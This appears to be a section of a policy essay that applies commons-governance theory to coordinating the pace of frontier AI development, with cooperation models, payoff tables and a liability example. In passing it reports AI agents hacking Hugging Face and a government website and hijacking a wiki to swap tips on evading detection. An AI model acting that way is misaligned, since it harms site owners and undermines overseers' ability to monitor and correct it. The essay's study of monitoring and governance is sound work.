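| Who bears the harm | Mainly the users | Mostly other people, some not yet born | Mostly outsiders, and everybody in a catastrophe |
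| Culture and institutions | Shared | Varied | Shared among American companies, varied between countries |
| Learning from experience | Good | Limited | Good after small accidents, impossible after a final one |

Chips and researchers are scarce, but developers buy or hire them, so they are private goods. Knowledge is not scarce in this way, since one company's use of a training method leaves just as much for the next. The sociologist David Rozas and colleagues, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*, left Stern's points about depletion out of their study of digital commons because an encyclopedia or a piece of free software does not wear out when people use it.

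The best candidate for a shared resource is the margin of safety, the distance between what AI can do and what people know how to control. Every developer depends on it, none can keep the others from using it up, and a company that races ahead shrinks it for everyone. The margin can also grow back. Firms that keep to the moving safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model resemble fishers who catch no more each year than the stock replaces.

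Fish breed if left alone, but the margin grows only if people do safety research, and Amodei thinks some of that research needs strong models to study. A long halt with little safety work would therefore achieve less than a closed season does for a fishery. One developer can also affect the margin more than one boat affects a fish stock. Most of the stock survives if five boats in six keep to their quotas, but if five developers in six pace themselves, the sixth alone may determine how much margin is left.

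The margin is also hard to measure. METR said it was not confident that the methods behind Anthropic's risk report would detect a higher risk. Stern warned that users of a poorly understood resource are tempted to believe the most optimistic estimate, so he added investment in science to Ostrom's list. AI monitors can count computing jobs and read code, but if researchers cannot say how much progress is safe, the monitors have no equivalent of a fishery's catch limit to check against.

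### What makes developers easier to organise

Developers also have some advantages over villagers. There are few of them, which affects more than how much monitoring is needed. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models the spread of ethical rules among AI researchers. Each researcher belongs to a group of N people and decides whether to follow a rule, which takes a share c of what they have. If too few follow it, everyone in the group faces a risk r of losing a share m of what they have. Researchers then tend to copy those who are doing better.

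A member's decision changes the outcome only when the group is exactly one person short. If P is the chance of that, following the rule pays better than ignoring it when

P × r × m > c.

P falls as groups grow. Suppose r × m is 0.2, the group needs half its members to follow the rule, and each of the others has a 50% chance of following it. Following the rule is then worth up to 6.3% of what a member has in a group of six, 3.5% in a group of 20, and 1.2% among the 193 member states of the UN agency UNESCO. LaCroix and Mohseni, who discuss UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation, concluded that small groups, low costs and a high perceived risk favour cooperation.

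If the danger depends on the fastest developer, however, half the group is not enough. The next table shows the largest cost worth bearing in a group of six, with r × m still at 0.2.

| Chance that each other developer holds back | If three of six are enough | If all six are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| 99% | almost nothing | 19.0% |

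A developer that trusts the others can leave the work to them if half the group is enough, but has a strong reason to hold back if everyone is needed. In the second case, almost no one would hold back at 50% trust, while at 90% they would give up more than a tenth of what they have. Cheap monitoring could help developers move from the first row towards the last, because each would see the others complying. The model leaves this out because it assumes that people who say they will cooperate do so.

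The need for all six also weakens one of LaCroix and Mohseni's suggestions, that many small voluntary groups should start first and let others copy their success. Research laboratories could adopt ethics rules this way. A pact among American developers would also be a small group, and the AI Futures Project thinks it may be good to start with domestic regulation, but such a pact would slow the race only until a developer outside it caught up. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, which limits how much American developers could slow down before they needed China to join.

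Developers can also do a great deal of monitoring. OpenAI said that its expanded internal monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, according to Heath, and the company added it for its own purposes. Few villages could spend a fifth as much on guards as on farming. Because the supply of chips is concentrated, inspectors also have an obvious place to start, unlike in a fishery open to any boat.

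Developers and their staff also share a fear of disaster. Altman told interviewers that the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and Leo Gao of OpenAI compared runaway AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everybody within ten years above 10%. In the model, people who perceive a higher risk will sacrifice more. Exaggerating the danger would still be unwise here, although LaCroix and Mohseni think that overstating it may do less harm than understating it, because developers who discovered the exaggeration would trust the next warning less. In Gan's game, too, countries that fear a race enough will not restart one to punish a cheat.

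### Differences that better monitoring can offset

A secret lead in AI might settle the contest permanently, and in the earlier calculations that possibility raised the share of breaches that monitors must catch from about 5% to about 32%. Stern made a similar point about global commons, where people cannot learn by trial and error if there is no second chance. Carbon dioxide goes on changing the climate for at least a thousand years after its release. AI monitors with good access might still catch 32% of breaches, and many breaches would leave time to learn from them. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Australian government website, and others hijacked a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits, partly to swap tips on evading detection. The world recovered from all three incidents, and the first led companies to pause and contributed to the calls for restraint. People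 can learn from such accidents only if they hear of them, and according to Nolan, outside researchers found that OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki. People could learn more from near-misses if monitors could report incidents without the developer's consent.

Villagers who expect their grandchildren to share a canal have a good reason to keep their word, but AI developers may think their contest will be over in a few years. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post argued that Anthropic would not fake a pause now, because it would lose trust for little gain, but might do so in the last few months before superintelligence. If that is right, a company's reputation is least reliable as a guarantee when cheating would be most dangerous. Reliable detection can partly make up for this, since a developer that expects rivals to catch it in time gains nothing even from a final breach. Deposits paid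 in advance would also help, because a company can lose them however soon the contest ends. Governments are in a better position than companies because the United States and China will have to deal with each other on trade and security for decades, whoever leads in AI.

Cows and grass change slowly, so Törbel could use a cow limit from 1517 for centuries. A limit on AI training might be out of date within a year. For resources that change, Stern recommended planning from the start to revise the rules. Monitors who read experiment logs every day could help by showing when a limit no longer restricts what it was meant to restrict.

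Some rules also go out of date more slowly than others. When Anthropic moved staff to security work in the summer, each team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its old job. Such a rule lasts until the work is done, whereas the delay to January ends on a set date. But somebody must judge whether the criteria are met, and a developer judging itself has reason to be lenient.

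Rules are easier to revise quickly when each covers one thing. LaCroix and Mohseni advise against combining many proposals, because a party that objects to any one of them may reject the package. The law that Amodei outlined in November has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. If a developer had an independent 80% chance of accepting each, it would have only a 33% chance of accepting all five. Evaluators would be a sensible first element, since the others are hard to enforce without them. Packages do have the advantage that parties can accept a rule they dislike in return for one they want.

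### Differences that it cannot offset

A village can keep an expelled member out of its forest, but nobody can take away what an AI developer knows. Amir notes that within a year of the United States tightening its controls on advanced chips, China's SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones, and he concludes that knowledge, once it spreads, "cannot be uninvented". Monitors can detect a leak of a training method but cannot reverse it, and each leak increases the number of parties who must hold back.

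A method is of little use to somebody without chips, so Amir goes too far when he says that the easy spread of knowledge takes away all leverage. That spread also helps with safety. A developer that publishes a good way to control its models can still use it, and rivals that adopt it restore part of the margin for everybody. Developers can publish and adopt such methods without any agreement, which raises few of the antitrust problems of a joint slowdown.

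The hardest difference to overcome is in who suffers from a breach. In the commons that Ostrom studied, the people who overused a resource were mostly the ones who lost it. Stern thought that in global commons the damage falls mainly on others, so heavy users may not want rules at all. Dasdan points out that if the gain from defecting is fixed and each actor bears only its share of the harm, the temptation to defect grows with the number of actors. There are few AI developers, but they share the harm with everyone else.

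Suppose a shortcut in safety testing earns a developer $1 billion and causes $10 billion of expected damage. If each of six developers bears 2% of the damage, or $200 million, and the public bears the rest, the developer that takes the shortcut still gains $800 million on balance. But the six together bear $1.2 billion of damage for every $1 billion that one of them earns, so they would all be better off with a rule against shortcuts, and cheap monitoring could help them keep it. If each bears only 1%, the six together bear $600 million. They would then prefer to have no rule, so better monitoring would make no difference, although the public would still lose more than $9 billion from each shortcut.

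Developers bear the largest share when a disaster would kill or ruin everyone, including them. They therefore have the strongest reason to police one another over loss of control, and a weaker one over attacks on other people's websites or criminal misuse of their models. For such harms, the law would have to make developers pay for more of the damage. The governments that signed the Paris Call recognised the need for legal frameworks that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. In the example, liability that raised each developer's share from 1% to 2% would make the six want the rule, but a court would have to impose it.
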